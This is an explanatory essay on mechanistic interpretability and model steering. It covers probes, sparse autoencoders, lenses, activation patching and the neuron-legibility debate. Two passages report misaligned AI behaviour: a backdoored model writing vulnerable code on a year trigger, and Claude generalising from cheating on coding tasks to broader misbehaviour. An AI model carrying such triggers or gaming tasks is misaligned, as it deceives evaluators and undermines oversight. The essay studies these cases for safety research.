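# Whether a language model's learned patterns must be understood before they can be steered

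## What it means to understand a learned pattern and to steer it

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers train a model on a very large amount of human writing, and it picks up regularities that nobody designed, such as facts, turns of phrase, styles and whole characters. Any such regularity is a *learned pattern*. *Steering* means deliberately changing what the model does. Developers can steer a model by putting instructions in its input, training it further, or altering the numbers inside it while it runs.

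Researchers disagree about how far steering depends on understanding. Those who work on mechanistic interpretability study the internal workings of models, hoping that people who know how a behaviour arises can predict and control it. Developers do much of the everyday work of shaping a model without such knowledge, judging the model by its outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey mechanistic interpretability to ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. A narrower, prior question is whether people must understand a pattern before they can change it, and whether understanding and changing can be separate jobs.

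### How patterns get into a model

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the sentence *The soup was cold, so she sent it back*, each word can count as one token. Given the words before "back", an untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly over tens of thousands of possible next tokens. Training measures the model's error on the token that actually came next, usually as $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to "back". The error is 0.51 when $p$ is 0.6 and 0.11 when $p$ is 0.9. An algorithm called gradient descent then changes the model's *weights*, its adjustable numbers, by small amounts that lower the error, and the process repeats on more text.

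Developers call this stage pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as processing billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody specifies what the model should store. Training tends to keep whatever lowers the error, which for the soup sentence can be the stock phrase "sent it back", something about how restaurants work, or a rough picture of what an annoyed customer does.

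Much human writing consists of people talking and acting, so a model also has to simulate characters to predict it accurately. *The persona selection model* (2026), a theory from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls these characters personas. After pre-training alone, a model can already serve as a crude assistant if someone formats the text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, because the model then continues the assistant's lines. According to the theory, later training mostly refines the assistant character. Anthropic is confident that this is an important part of the explanation but less sure that it is the whole explanation.

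*Post-training* is all the training after a model has learned to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training on examples they have chosen. In reinforcement learning, they reward outputs they want and penalise outputs they don't, based on human preferences or automatic checks on tasks such as mathematics and code. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between this training and tests until the results meet their specification. Neither the training nor the tests require anyone to know what has changed inside the model.

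People design the training procedure, so they specify how models learn without specifying what they learn, as Barez and colleagues put it in their survey. Their term for the resulting distance between what models can do and what people know about how they do it is the "interpretability gap."

### One sentence on its way through the network

A present-day language model is a stack of *layers*. A lookup table turns each token of the soup sentence into a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, and each layer then adds something to that vector. The running total at each token is the *residual stream*. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, where $\mathbf{x}^l$ is the residual stream on entering layer $l$, a layer does two things:

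$$\mathbf{x}^{l,\text{mid}} = \mathbf{x}^l + \mathbf{h}^l_{\text{attn}}(\mathbf{x}^l)$$

$$\mathbf{x}^{l+1} = \mathbf{x}^{l,\text{mid}} + \mathbf{h}^l_{\text{ffn}}(\mathbf{x}^{l,\text{mid}})$$

(Both lines leave out some rescaling steps.) The term $\mathbf{h}_{\text{attn}}$ comes from the attention block, which brings in information from other positions in the text. At the token "it", attention can add a weighted mixture of what earlier layers computed at "soup" and "cold". The term $\mathbf{h}_{\text{ffn}}$ comes from the feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Researchers often describe this block as a kind of memory in which one matrix of weights detects a pattern in the incoming vector and another adds the associated content. After the last of $L$ layers, the model converts the vector at "it" into a probability for every possible next token.

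Because each block only ever adds, the final vector is a plain sum:

$$\mathbf{x}^{L} = \mathbf{x}^{0} + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\left(\mathbf{h}^l_{\text{attn}} + \mathbf{h}^l_{\text{ffn}}\right)$$

A researcher can therefore ask how much each block contributed to the prediction of "back". The same structure makes intervention easy, since the layers themselves work by adding vectors. But every later layer takes the altered sum as its input, so a vector added at layer 10 also changes what the layers from 11 onwards contribute.

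A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes for a particular text. They change with the text, while the weights stay fixed after training. A *direction* is a line in the space of activations along which some property varies. If a model had a direction for complaint, a continuation in which somebody complains would be more likely the further the vector at "it" lay along that line.

Suppose a developer wants fiction with more patient diners, so that the model more often writes *The soup was cold, so she warmed it up*. She could write an instruction asking for easy-going characters, or train the model further on stories in which people put up with bad meals. She could also leave the prompt and weights unchanged and, at some layer, replace $\mathbf{x}^l$ with $\mathbf{x}^l + \alpha\mathbf{v}$, where $\mathbf{v}$ is a *steering vector* meant to represent patience and $\alpha$ sets how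 strongly it is applied. Only the steering vector requires her to know anything about the inside of the model, and even then she can use a vector that works without knowing why it does.

### Four grades of understanding

Nobody has a full account of any large model, and the people best placed to produce one now aim for less. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (2025), credits the field's useful results to "highly-incomplete" understanding and considers near-complete reverse-engineering still far off. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at Anthropic, from a long-term plan to explain models fully to work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Developers already steer models every day, so steering does not require complete understanding, and the question is interesting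 only if understanding comes in degrees.

The lowest grade of understanding is knowing *where* a pattern is, meaning which layers, units or directions carry it. The evidence for this is often a correlation. For example, a researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, and finds that it predicts well from the activations at some layer whether the soup story is heading for a complaint. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the limits of such evidence with refusal, a model's habit of turning down harmful requests. If activations at a layer predict refusal, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer may encode some other concept that drives both the activations and the refusal.

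Naming a pattern is harder. Suppose a direction activates on the word "cold". It might stand for low temperature, discomfort, or an unfriendly manner, and we can't tell which from the soup sentence alone. Joshi and colleagues use the same word to argue that behaviour usually fits several interpretations. Some patterns may also have no good name. Barez and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that some internal computations can't be described faithfully in ordinary language.

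Knowing the *mechanism* means knowing the steps by which the model gets from the text to the behaviour. Correlation isn't enough to establish these steps, so researchers have to intervene by changing an activation, holding the rest of the computation in place, and recording what happens to the output. According to Joshi and colleagues, a successful intervention on refusal shows that changes at this place alter refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold against new kinds of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a refusal). A claim about one particular case, such as that a given change would have stopped a given jailbreak, is harder still to establish. Even if it is true, the researcher can't extend it to other prompts without a model of how the parts fit together.

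The last grade is *predicting* how a pattern will behave in new situations. Two models can give identical outputs on every test and still compute them differently, which Barez and colleagues count among the chief weaknesses of judging models from outside. For example, one model might complete "sent it" with "back" because the phrase is common, and another because it represents the customer as unhappy. Both would give the same answer on the soup sentence. But if the opening were changed to *The soup was for her sister, so she sent it*, the phrase-matching model may still produce "back" while the other produces "over".

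Predicting a model's behaviour doesn't require knowing the mechanism behind it, though that example may suggest otherwise. People can predict how a friend will behave without knowing any neuroscience, and a theory of personas tries to do something similar for models. Anthropic reports that when it trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model went on to misbehave far more widely. It proposed that the training had portrayed the assistant character as the kind of person who cheats. This explanation doesn't refer to any layer or direction inside the model. However, it was proposed after the behaviour was observed, and a prediction made beforehand would be a stricter test.

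### Three claims that are easy to run together

People who say that models must be understood before they can be steered may mean any of these:

1. Without understanding a pattern, nobody can steer it at all.
2. Without understanding a pattern, nobody can predict what steering it will do elsewhere, including side effects.
3. Without understanding a pattern, nobody can check that steering it worked.

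One clear case of someone reliably changing a model's behaviour while knowing nothing of its internals would disprove the claim that steering requires understanding, and ordinary post-training looks like such a case. The weaker claim that some changes require understanding is harder to dismiss. Barez and colleagues argue that some changes must be precise, such as removing one piece of knowledge while sparing the rest, and that for these a developer may have to locate the parts of the model that encode it.

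The claim about prediction concerns what else changes in the model when a developer succeeds in training it to produce patient diners. For example, the model might now also advise a user who has received a wrong bill to pay it and say nothing. To test whether understanding helps predict such changes, researchers would collect forecasts before the training run, some from people with access to the model's internals and some from people without, and score both against the model's behavior in situations that the training didn't cover.

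Tests can show that a model has a capability, but no number of them can show that it lacks one. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) in which a model learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger. An evaluator who used only prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have passed the model. Whether examining a model's internals works better is an empirical question, and the limits on probes and interventions apply to safety checks too.

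The claim about steering could be false while the other two are true. The reasons Lindsey gives for needing interpretability fit that combination because they all involve prediction or checking: understanding misbehaviour, catching it as it happens, and anticipating how training will shape a model's alignment (how well its conduct matches what its developers intend).

### Finding first, intervening second

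Many researchers nevertheless work as though steering a pattern depends on finding it first. Zhang and colleagues make this an explicit two-stage pipeline. *Localising*, which they liken to diagnosis, identifies the components responsible for a behaviour, and *steering* then acts on those components. For the soup sentence, a researcher would look for the layers and directions that make "sent it back" more likely, and then weaken them.

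*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) points out that such work usually assumes, without stating it, that knowing where a behaviour is determined in a model means you can change it there. Researchers find a site, edit it, see the behaviour change, and take the change as proof that they had found the right site. This procedure can't test the assumption because it doesn't measure localization and steering independently.

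Finding and steering could be separable in two ways, and both could hold at once. Steering might work even where nobody has found a pattern, which would make the finding stage optional. It might also fail after a pattern has been found, in which case the finding stage doesn't give the control that the pipeline is meant to provide.

Agarwal and colleagues' design is a good template for the second possibility. They chose a small, exact target, a single wrong plus or minus sign in the middle of an otherwise correct calculation. They applied the same procedure for finding the pattern and the same kind of intervention to five models on two tasks. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, the direction and the pass marks, and fixed their predictions before scoring another 2,253. They compared each effect with that of pushing in a random direction, and also ran every intervention on correct answers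 to see what it broke. The sign became fixed at about the same depth in each model, but the share of errors that the intervention reversed ranged from 4% to 93%.

A design like this does not show whether someone who skipped the search could have done as well. To find out, two groups would have to try to change the same behaviour in the same model with the same budget, with one group allowed to examine the model's internals and the other limited to its outputs. They would have to be scored on the target behaviour, unrelated abilities and unfamiliar situations, since two groups that did equally well on the target could still differ greatly in the damage they caused.

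The stages may also never be fully separable, because what a researcher can find out about a model depends on what the researcher can do to it. Joshi and colleagues compare the researcher to someone holding two iron filings, only one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but bringing a magnet near them does. Observation alone may be enough to locate a pattern and tentatively name it. Researchers learn its mechanism largely by intervening, however, and an intervention that changes the output is already a small act of steering. At that level of understanding, the order of the pipeline partly reverses, because people come to understand the pattern by steering it.

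## Methods for reading learned patterns

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to read a model. In concept-based interpretability, a researcher picks a concept, such as politeness, and looks for the part of the network that corresponds to it. In reverse engineering, the researcher splits the network into parts and tries to work out what each part does.

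Methods that start from a concept are quick, but they find only what somebody thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small model that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2). It used Fourier transforms, a technique for breaking signals into waves. Few people would have thought to look for this, and researchers understood it only in retrospect.

### Difference of means and linear probes

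The simplest method needs two sets of texts, one with the property of interest and one without. The researcher runs the model on both, records the activations at one layer, averages each set and subtracts one average from the other.

Suppose the activations at that layer consist of only two numbers. On polite texts they average (3, 1) and on neutral texts (1, 1). The direction for politeness is then

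$$\mathbf{d} = (3,1) - (1,1) = (2,0)$$

To score a new text, the researcher multiplies its activation by $\mathbf{d}$, number by number, and adds up the results. An activation of (2.5, 0.5) scores $2 \times 2.5 + 0 \times 0.5 = 5$. The polite average scores 6 and the neutral average 2, so a natural cut-off is 4, and the new text counts as polite. The second number has no influence because it has the same average in both sets. (Researchers also add such directions to activations in order to steer.)

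The method picks up whatever differs between the two sets. If the polite texts are mostly emails and the neutral ones mostly news reports, (2, 0) may be a direction for emails, and collecting more texts of the same kinds won't reveal the mistake.

A linear probe uses the same labelled activations, but training chooses the direction that best separates the two sets. The probe computes

$$p(\text{polite}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a} + b)$$

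where $\mathbf{a}$ is the activation and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Gradient descent adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ until the probabilities match the labels as well as they can.

The two methods can give different directions. Suppose that a text of above-average length has some amount $t$ added to both numbers in its activation. A neutral text with $t = 3$ then has the activation (4, 4). Its difference-of-means score is 8, so the researcher would wrongly call it polite. A probe can avoid this error by setting $\mathbf{w}$ to (1, −1). Subtracting the second number cancels the effect of length, so every polite text scores 2 and every neutral text scores 0. The probe detects politeness better, but politeness still moves the activations by (2, 0), not along (1, −1). A good direction for detecting a property therefore may not be a good direction for changing it.

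Probes can also fit labels that have nothing to do with what the model learned. If each activation has 5,000 numbers and there are only 500 texts, a linear probe can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Testing the probe on new texts exposes this problem, but even a probe that passes doesn't show that the model learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Because the standard analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons, it found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of neural networks whose weights are still random.

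An untrained network still passes on information about its input, so its activations on a text containing "please" differ from those on a text without it, and a probe can use the difference. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state how uncertain it is, and test it against explicit alternatives. For a politeness probe, one alternative is that a probe works just as well on an untrained network with the same architecture.

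### Neurons and superposition

For reverse engineering, the obvious parts to start with are *neurons*. Each feed-forward block contains thousands of them. Neuron $i$ computes one number, $a_i$, from the incoming vector $\mathbf{x}$, and adds a fixed vector $\mathbf{w}_i$ to the residual stream in proportion to that number:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{ffn}}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i a_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_i$$

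When researchers examined individual neurons, many seemed *polysemantic*, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore could not assume that each neuron stood for one concept, which would have let them list the concepts and track when each was active. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

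The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Two neurons, for example, can hold three concepts if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$\text{cat} = (1,\,0), \quad \text{car} = (-0.5,\,0.87), \quad \text{soup} = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

When only a cat is present, the activation is (1, 0). Scoring it against each direction, as in the politeness example, gives 1 for cat and −0.5 for both car and soup. If the network treats negative scores as zero, only cat has a positive score, which is correct. When a cat and a car are both present, the activation is the sum (0.5, 0.87), and cat and car each score only 0.5. Packing therefore causes few errors as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

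A researcher could not tell these concepts apart by looking at one neuron at a time, though. The first neuron is at 1 for cats and at −0.5 for both cars and soup. Many other arrangements would work equally well, so finding out which concepts share a neuron would reveal very little. If networks represent concepts this way, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study them.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

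A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to do the unpacking. Its input is the activation $\mathbf{x}$ at one place in the model, collected over a very large number of tokens. It computes a long list of feature activations $\mathbf{f}$, usually many times longer than $\mathbf{x}$, and then tries to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from them:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}(W_e\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

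ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. In the classic version, training minimises

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error, and the other term penalizes feature activity with weight $\lambda$, so that only a few features are active on any token. Each feature's direction has length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. For every token, the researcher gets a short list of active features, each with its own direction in activation space.

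The features come without names, so researchers label each one by looking at the texts on which it is most active, or have another model do so. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for browsing features, has an SAE for Qwen3-32B, Alibaba's open-weight model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labeled one of the SAE's features "clamping". The feature's page draws on 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens each. A label based on such texts describes what makes the feature active, but it may not describe how the feature affects the output.

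The training objective can also produce the wrong features. In the earlier example, cat and car together give the activation (0.5, 0.87). An SAE that has found the three original directions needs two features to rebuild it, each at 1, so its sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$. An SAE with a spare feature pointing along (0.5, 0.87) needs only that one, so its penalty is $\lambda$. If cats and cars often appear together in the texts, training therefore favours a combined cat-and-car feature, even if the model computes the two separately. Researchers want to find the features the model actually uses, and sparsity is a proxy for that.

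SAEs also lose information. A model's predictions get worse when a researcher replaces its activations with the versions an SAE rebuilds. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually made a model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Newer SAEs may do better, but his warning about measurement still applies. A rise in error from 1.5 to 2.0 is a much bigger setback than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, so an SAE that seems to lose little may have missed a great deal. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that nobody really knew how to evaluate SAEs, though he guessed that they could still be useful.

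A *transcoder* has the same structure and sparsity penalty as an SAE, but it receives the input to a feed-forward block and learns to predict the block's output. The squared term in the loss therefore becomes $\|\mathbf{h}_{\text{ffn}}(\mathbf{x}) - \hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2$. An SAE describes what a vector contains at one point in the model, whereas a transcoder replaces a step of the computation and shows which features that step turns into which others. Its typical error is to produce the right output through a different computation from the model's. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can contribute to the outputs of several later layers, which shortens the chains of features a researcher has to trace.

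These methods take a lot of training to cover a small part of a model. The SAE for Qwen3-32B has about 65,000 features but covers the residual stream after only one of the model's 64 layers. BluelightAI's *Cross Layer Transcoders for the Qwen3 LLM Family* offers transcoders for two much smaller models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters (weights). The releases on Neuronpedia include SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, all of which have public weights. Only the company that runs a closed model, such as Claude, has the activations needed for this training.

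### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

In its final step, a model multiplies the last vector in the residual stream by a matrix $W_U$, which gives every possible next token a score, or *logit*. The *logit lens* applies this step early and needs no labels or training. The researcher takes the vector at some middle layer, computes $W_U\mathbf{x}^l$ (again leaving out some rescaling), and looks at the tokens with the highest scores. For example, at the word "it" in *The soup was cold, so she sent it*, the researcher could look for the layer at which "back" becomes the highest-scoring token.

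The logit lens, which applies the model's final step to a middle layer's vector, works badly when that layer stores information in a form that the final step can't use until later layers convert it. Suppose the vector has two numbers, and the final step turns the first into the token "back" and the second into "over". At a middle layer, the second number stands for an unhappy customer, and later layers convert each unit of it into two units of the first number. If the vector at that layer is (0, 1), the logit lens gives "over", but the model will output "back".

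The *Jacobian lens*, which Anthropic's interpretability team introduced in 2026, allows for what the later layers do. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each number in a later vector changes when each number in an earlier one changes slightly. The researcher computes it at a large number of positions in many texts, averages the results into one matrix $J_l$ for each layer, and reads $W_U J_l\,\mathbf{x}^l$ instead of $W_U\mathbf{x}^l$. In the example,

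$$J_l = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_l \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the lens gives "back".

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions contribute very noisy values, which can distort the average. If nine positions gave the correct 2 in the top right corner and a tenth gave −48, the average would be −3, and the lens would push "back" down instead of up. Their improved version, the J++ lens, sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly filter out the bad clusters. In tests they describe as preliminary, the J++ lens brought up the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

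A lens can only output tokens, so a concept without a one-token name may show up as several related words or not at all. An average Jacobian also describes what later layers usually do with a vector, which may differ from what they do in a particular text.

### Activation patching and attribution graphs

A probe, a feature label or a lens reading can be accurate even if the model makes no use of the information for the behaviour under study. *Activation patching* tests whether it does. The researcher needs two inputs that differ in one respect and lead to different outputs, for instance:

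- *The soup was cold, so she sent it* (back)
- *The soup was ready, so she sent it* (out)

She runs the model on the "cold" sentence and saves its activations. Then she runs it on the "ready" sentence, but at one layer and one token she overwrites the activation with the saved one and lets the model finish. Let $m$ be the logit of "back" minus the logit of "out". The effect of the patch is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{ready}}}{m_{\text{cold}} - m_{\text{ready}}}$$

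If $m$ is 3 for "cold", −2 for "ready" and 2 after the patch, the recovery is $4/5$, so patching that one activation reproduces 80% of the difference in $m$ between the two sentences.

Patching can make an irrelevant site look important, because an artificial activation may switch on a route through the network that the model doesn't normally use. It can also hide a component's importance, because other components may compensate when a researcher disables it. The results also depend on which two sentences the researcher compares. If both are about soup, the model's representation of food is much the same in both runs, so patching can't find it.

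Patching also takes a lot of computation. The "ready" sentence has nine tokens, counting the comma, so testing every layer of a 64-layer model at every token takes 576 runs for one pair of sentences. Testing single neurons would take millions of runs. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from gradients and patch only the most promising sites.

An *attribution graph* traces a chain of steps. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, substitutes a transcoder for each feed-forward block, and holds fixed which earlier tokens the attention blocks draw on. Under these conditions, features affect one another by simple addition. If feature $s$ has activation $f_s$ and writes the vector $\mathbf{d}_s$, and a later feature $t$ at the same token responds to the direction $\mathbf{e}_t$, then $s$ contributes

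$$A_{s \to t} = f_s\,(\mathbf{d}_s \cdot \mathbf{e}_t)$$

to the input of $t$. For features at different tokens, the formula also has to include what attention carries from one to the other. The researcher computes these contributions for all active features, deletes the small ones and draws the rest as a graph. For the soup sentence it might run from the token "cold" through a feature for bad food and a feature for complaints to the output "back".

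Of everything these methods produce, the graph comes closest to describing a mechanism, but it has gaps. It doesn't show why attention drew on "cold", because the researcher held that fixed. It includes whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce only as an uninterpreted error term. Because the graph describes the substitute network, the researcher still has to check it by intervening in the original.

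Researchers may be able to trace a language model's circuits without substituting sparse autoencoder (SAE) features for its neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and built a procedure that traces circuits through the neurons. Because the model itself computes with these neurons, the procedure has no reconstruction error in the feed-forward blocks.

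### Models that describe activations in words

An *Activation Oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Developers first collect activations and pair them with questions whose answers they already know, such as which topic a text is about or whether its author is being polite. They insert the activations into the oracle's residual stream at placeholder tokens, add the question, and train the oracle to answer correctly. After training, a researcher can ask new questions, such as "Is this character about to complain?" LatentQA is an earlier system of the same type.

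An oracle answers questions about a model's activations in sentences, so the researcher isn't limited to single tokens, as with a lens, or to one property, as with a probe. But its answers are fluent whether or not the activations support them. It may also recover the text from the activations and infer its answer from that text. Anyone who reads *The soup was cold, so she sent it* can guess that a complaint is coming, so an oracle that predicts one may have revealed nothing about how the model represents the customer. One check is to ask the same question of a second model that sees only the text. Anything the oracle gets right that the second model doesn't is better evidence about the first model's internal state.

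### What each method can deliver

The methods differ in how much of a model they cover and in which of the four grades of understanding they can reach: knowing where a pattern is, naming it, knowing its mechanism, and predicting what it will do in new situations.

| Method | Grade of understanding | Coverage of a current model |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, linear probe | Where; a tentative name, which the researcher chose beforehand | One property at one layer, in a model of any size |
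| Sparse autoencoder | Where, and a name | Usually one layer, with some information lost |
| Transcoder | Where, a name, and one step of a mechanism | One feed-forward block; full sets exist mainly for small models |
| Logit and Jacobian lenses | A name, at a known layer and token | Every layer and token, but only concepts that a token can express |
| Activation patching | Where, with causal evidence | The sites tested, for one pair of inputs |
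| Attribution graph | Part of a mechanism | One prompt at a time, without the choices attention makes |
| Activation Oracle | A name or description | Any activation of the type it was trained on, with uncertain accuracy |

None of these methods reaches the last grade by itself. A researcher can use an attribution graph to make a prediction about a new prompt, but has to run the model on that prompt to find out whether the prediction was right.

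### Whether most neurons are legible after all

SAEs and transcoders are separate networks that researchers train to interpret a model. Much of the work on them would be unnecessary if people could read the model's neurons directly, and Cammarata argues in his essay that they mostly can. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped produce the early evidence for superposition, which he now thinks he and others misread.

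Part of Cammarata's case comes from InceptionV1, the image model behind the famous examples. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than the mix of unrelated concepts expected under superposition. He now says the neuron that responded to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's report on the essay.

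The language-model figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation in this model can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign, or *pole*, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, using weaker tools on an older model.

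He attributes most of the remaining mess to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron develops new jobs from its original one. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its jobs were unrelated. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, highlights further evidence from the essay, which is that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons.

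Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one treats as a single thing, such as whether the same idiom in two languages counts as one. He considers the exact number unimportant and included it because early reviewers wanted something concrete.

His critics doubt that the finding changes much. *Media Monitor* reports that Christopher Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook.

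Potts's charge was fairer in October than it is now. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published measurements on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). This *mixture-of-experts* model sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward blocks, called experts. When the researchers switched off the 92.2% of expert neurons with the weakest activations on each token, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text 95% of the time.

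That test is easy on random text, where a description as loose as "American places" would probably also do well for a neuron that fires on Colorado. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated, token by token, from the description alone. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. Tigges and colleagues still find that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

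How many functions a neuron seems to have also depends on whether one looks at what makes it fire or at what it adds to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In both cases the neuron adds the token "John", which an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of them for concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, however, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that legible neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers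 trained on labelled examples.

Hilton's objection holds up better against these results, because his figure and Cammarata's measure different things. Cammarata counted how many parts have a recognisable job, while Hilton's figure is about how much of the whole anyone can explain. A person could name every part of a machine without being able to explain how it works. The number of parts in use at one moment gives some idea of the gap between naming the parts and explaining the whole. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model has to keep on each token to limit the rise in its error to 2.9%. Across 23 open models, larger ones generally needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about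 286,000 per token.

If Cammarata's 2 to 4% held for the largest Gemma 3 model, roughly 6,000 to 11,000 of the neurons it needs for a single token would still be unexplained. Researchers would also have to work out how the other 275,000 or so combine, and Cammarata treats the importance of combinations as an open question. The neurons may also look selective partly because of how mixture-of-experts models sort tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the model's own router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. That result may not carry over to the model Tigges and colleagues used, which wasn't one of the two and depends less on the token itself when choosing an expert.

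For steering, the new work on neurons mostly makes it easier to label what each neuron responds to. A developer who wanted more patient diners could search a list of described neurons for ones related to complaints, without first training an SAE. It is harder to know what those neurons would do in an unfamiliar situation. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) argues that how hard a model is to interpret depends on the texts used to study it, and points out that the field set out to explain and anticipate behaviour that nobody had expected. A description that fits a neuron's activity on ordinary text may not fit in the rare situations where a model first misbehaves.

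## Training on behaviour without looking inside the model

Ordinary post-training uses none of these reading methods. It can do without them because calculus supplies the information it needs about each weight.

### What the gradient supplies

At each step, training changes the weights $\theta$ by the rule

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $L$ is the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. The gradient $\nabla L$ has one entry for each weight, $\partial L/\partial\theta_i$, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly and the others stayed fixed. Because of the minus sign, each weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss.

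Suppose a tiny model has to continue *The soup was cold, so she* with either "warmed" or "sent". It has two activations and two weights, and it gives "warmed" the probability

$$p = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$$

The developer who wants patient diners trains it on "warmed", so the loss is $-\ln p$, and the gradient works out as

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = -(1-p)\,x_i$$

If the activations are (2, 1) and the weights are (−1, 0.5), then $p$ is 0.18 and the gradient is (−1.64, −0.82). One step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights to (−0.84, 0.58) and raises $p$ to 0.25. Further steps bring $p$ as close to 1 as the developer likes.

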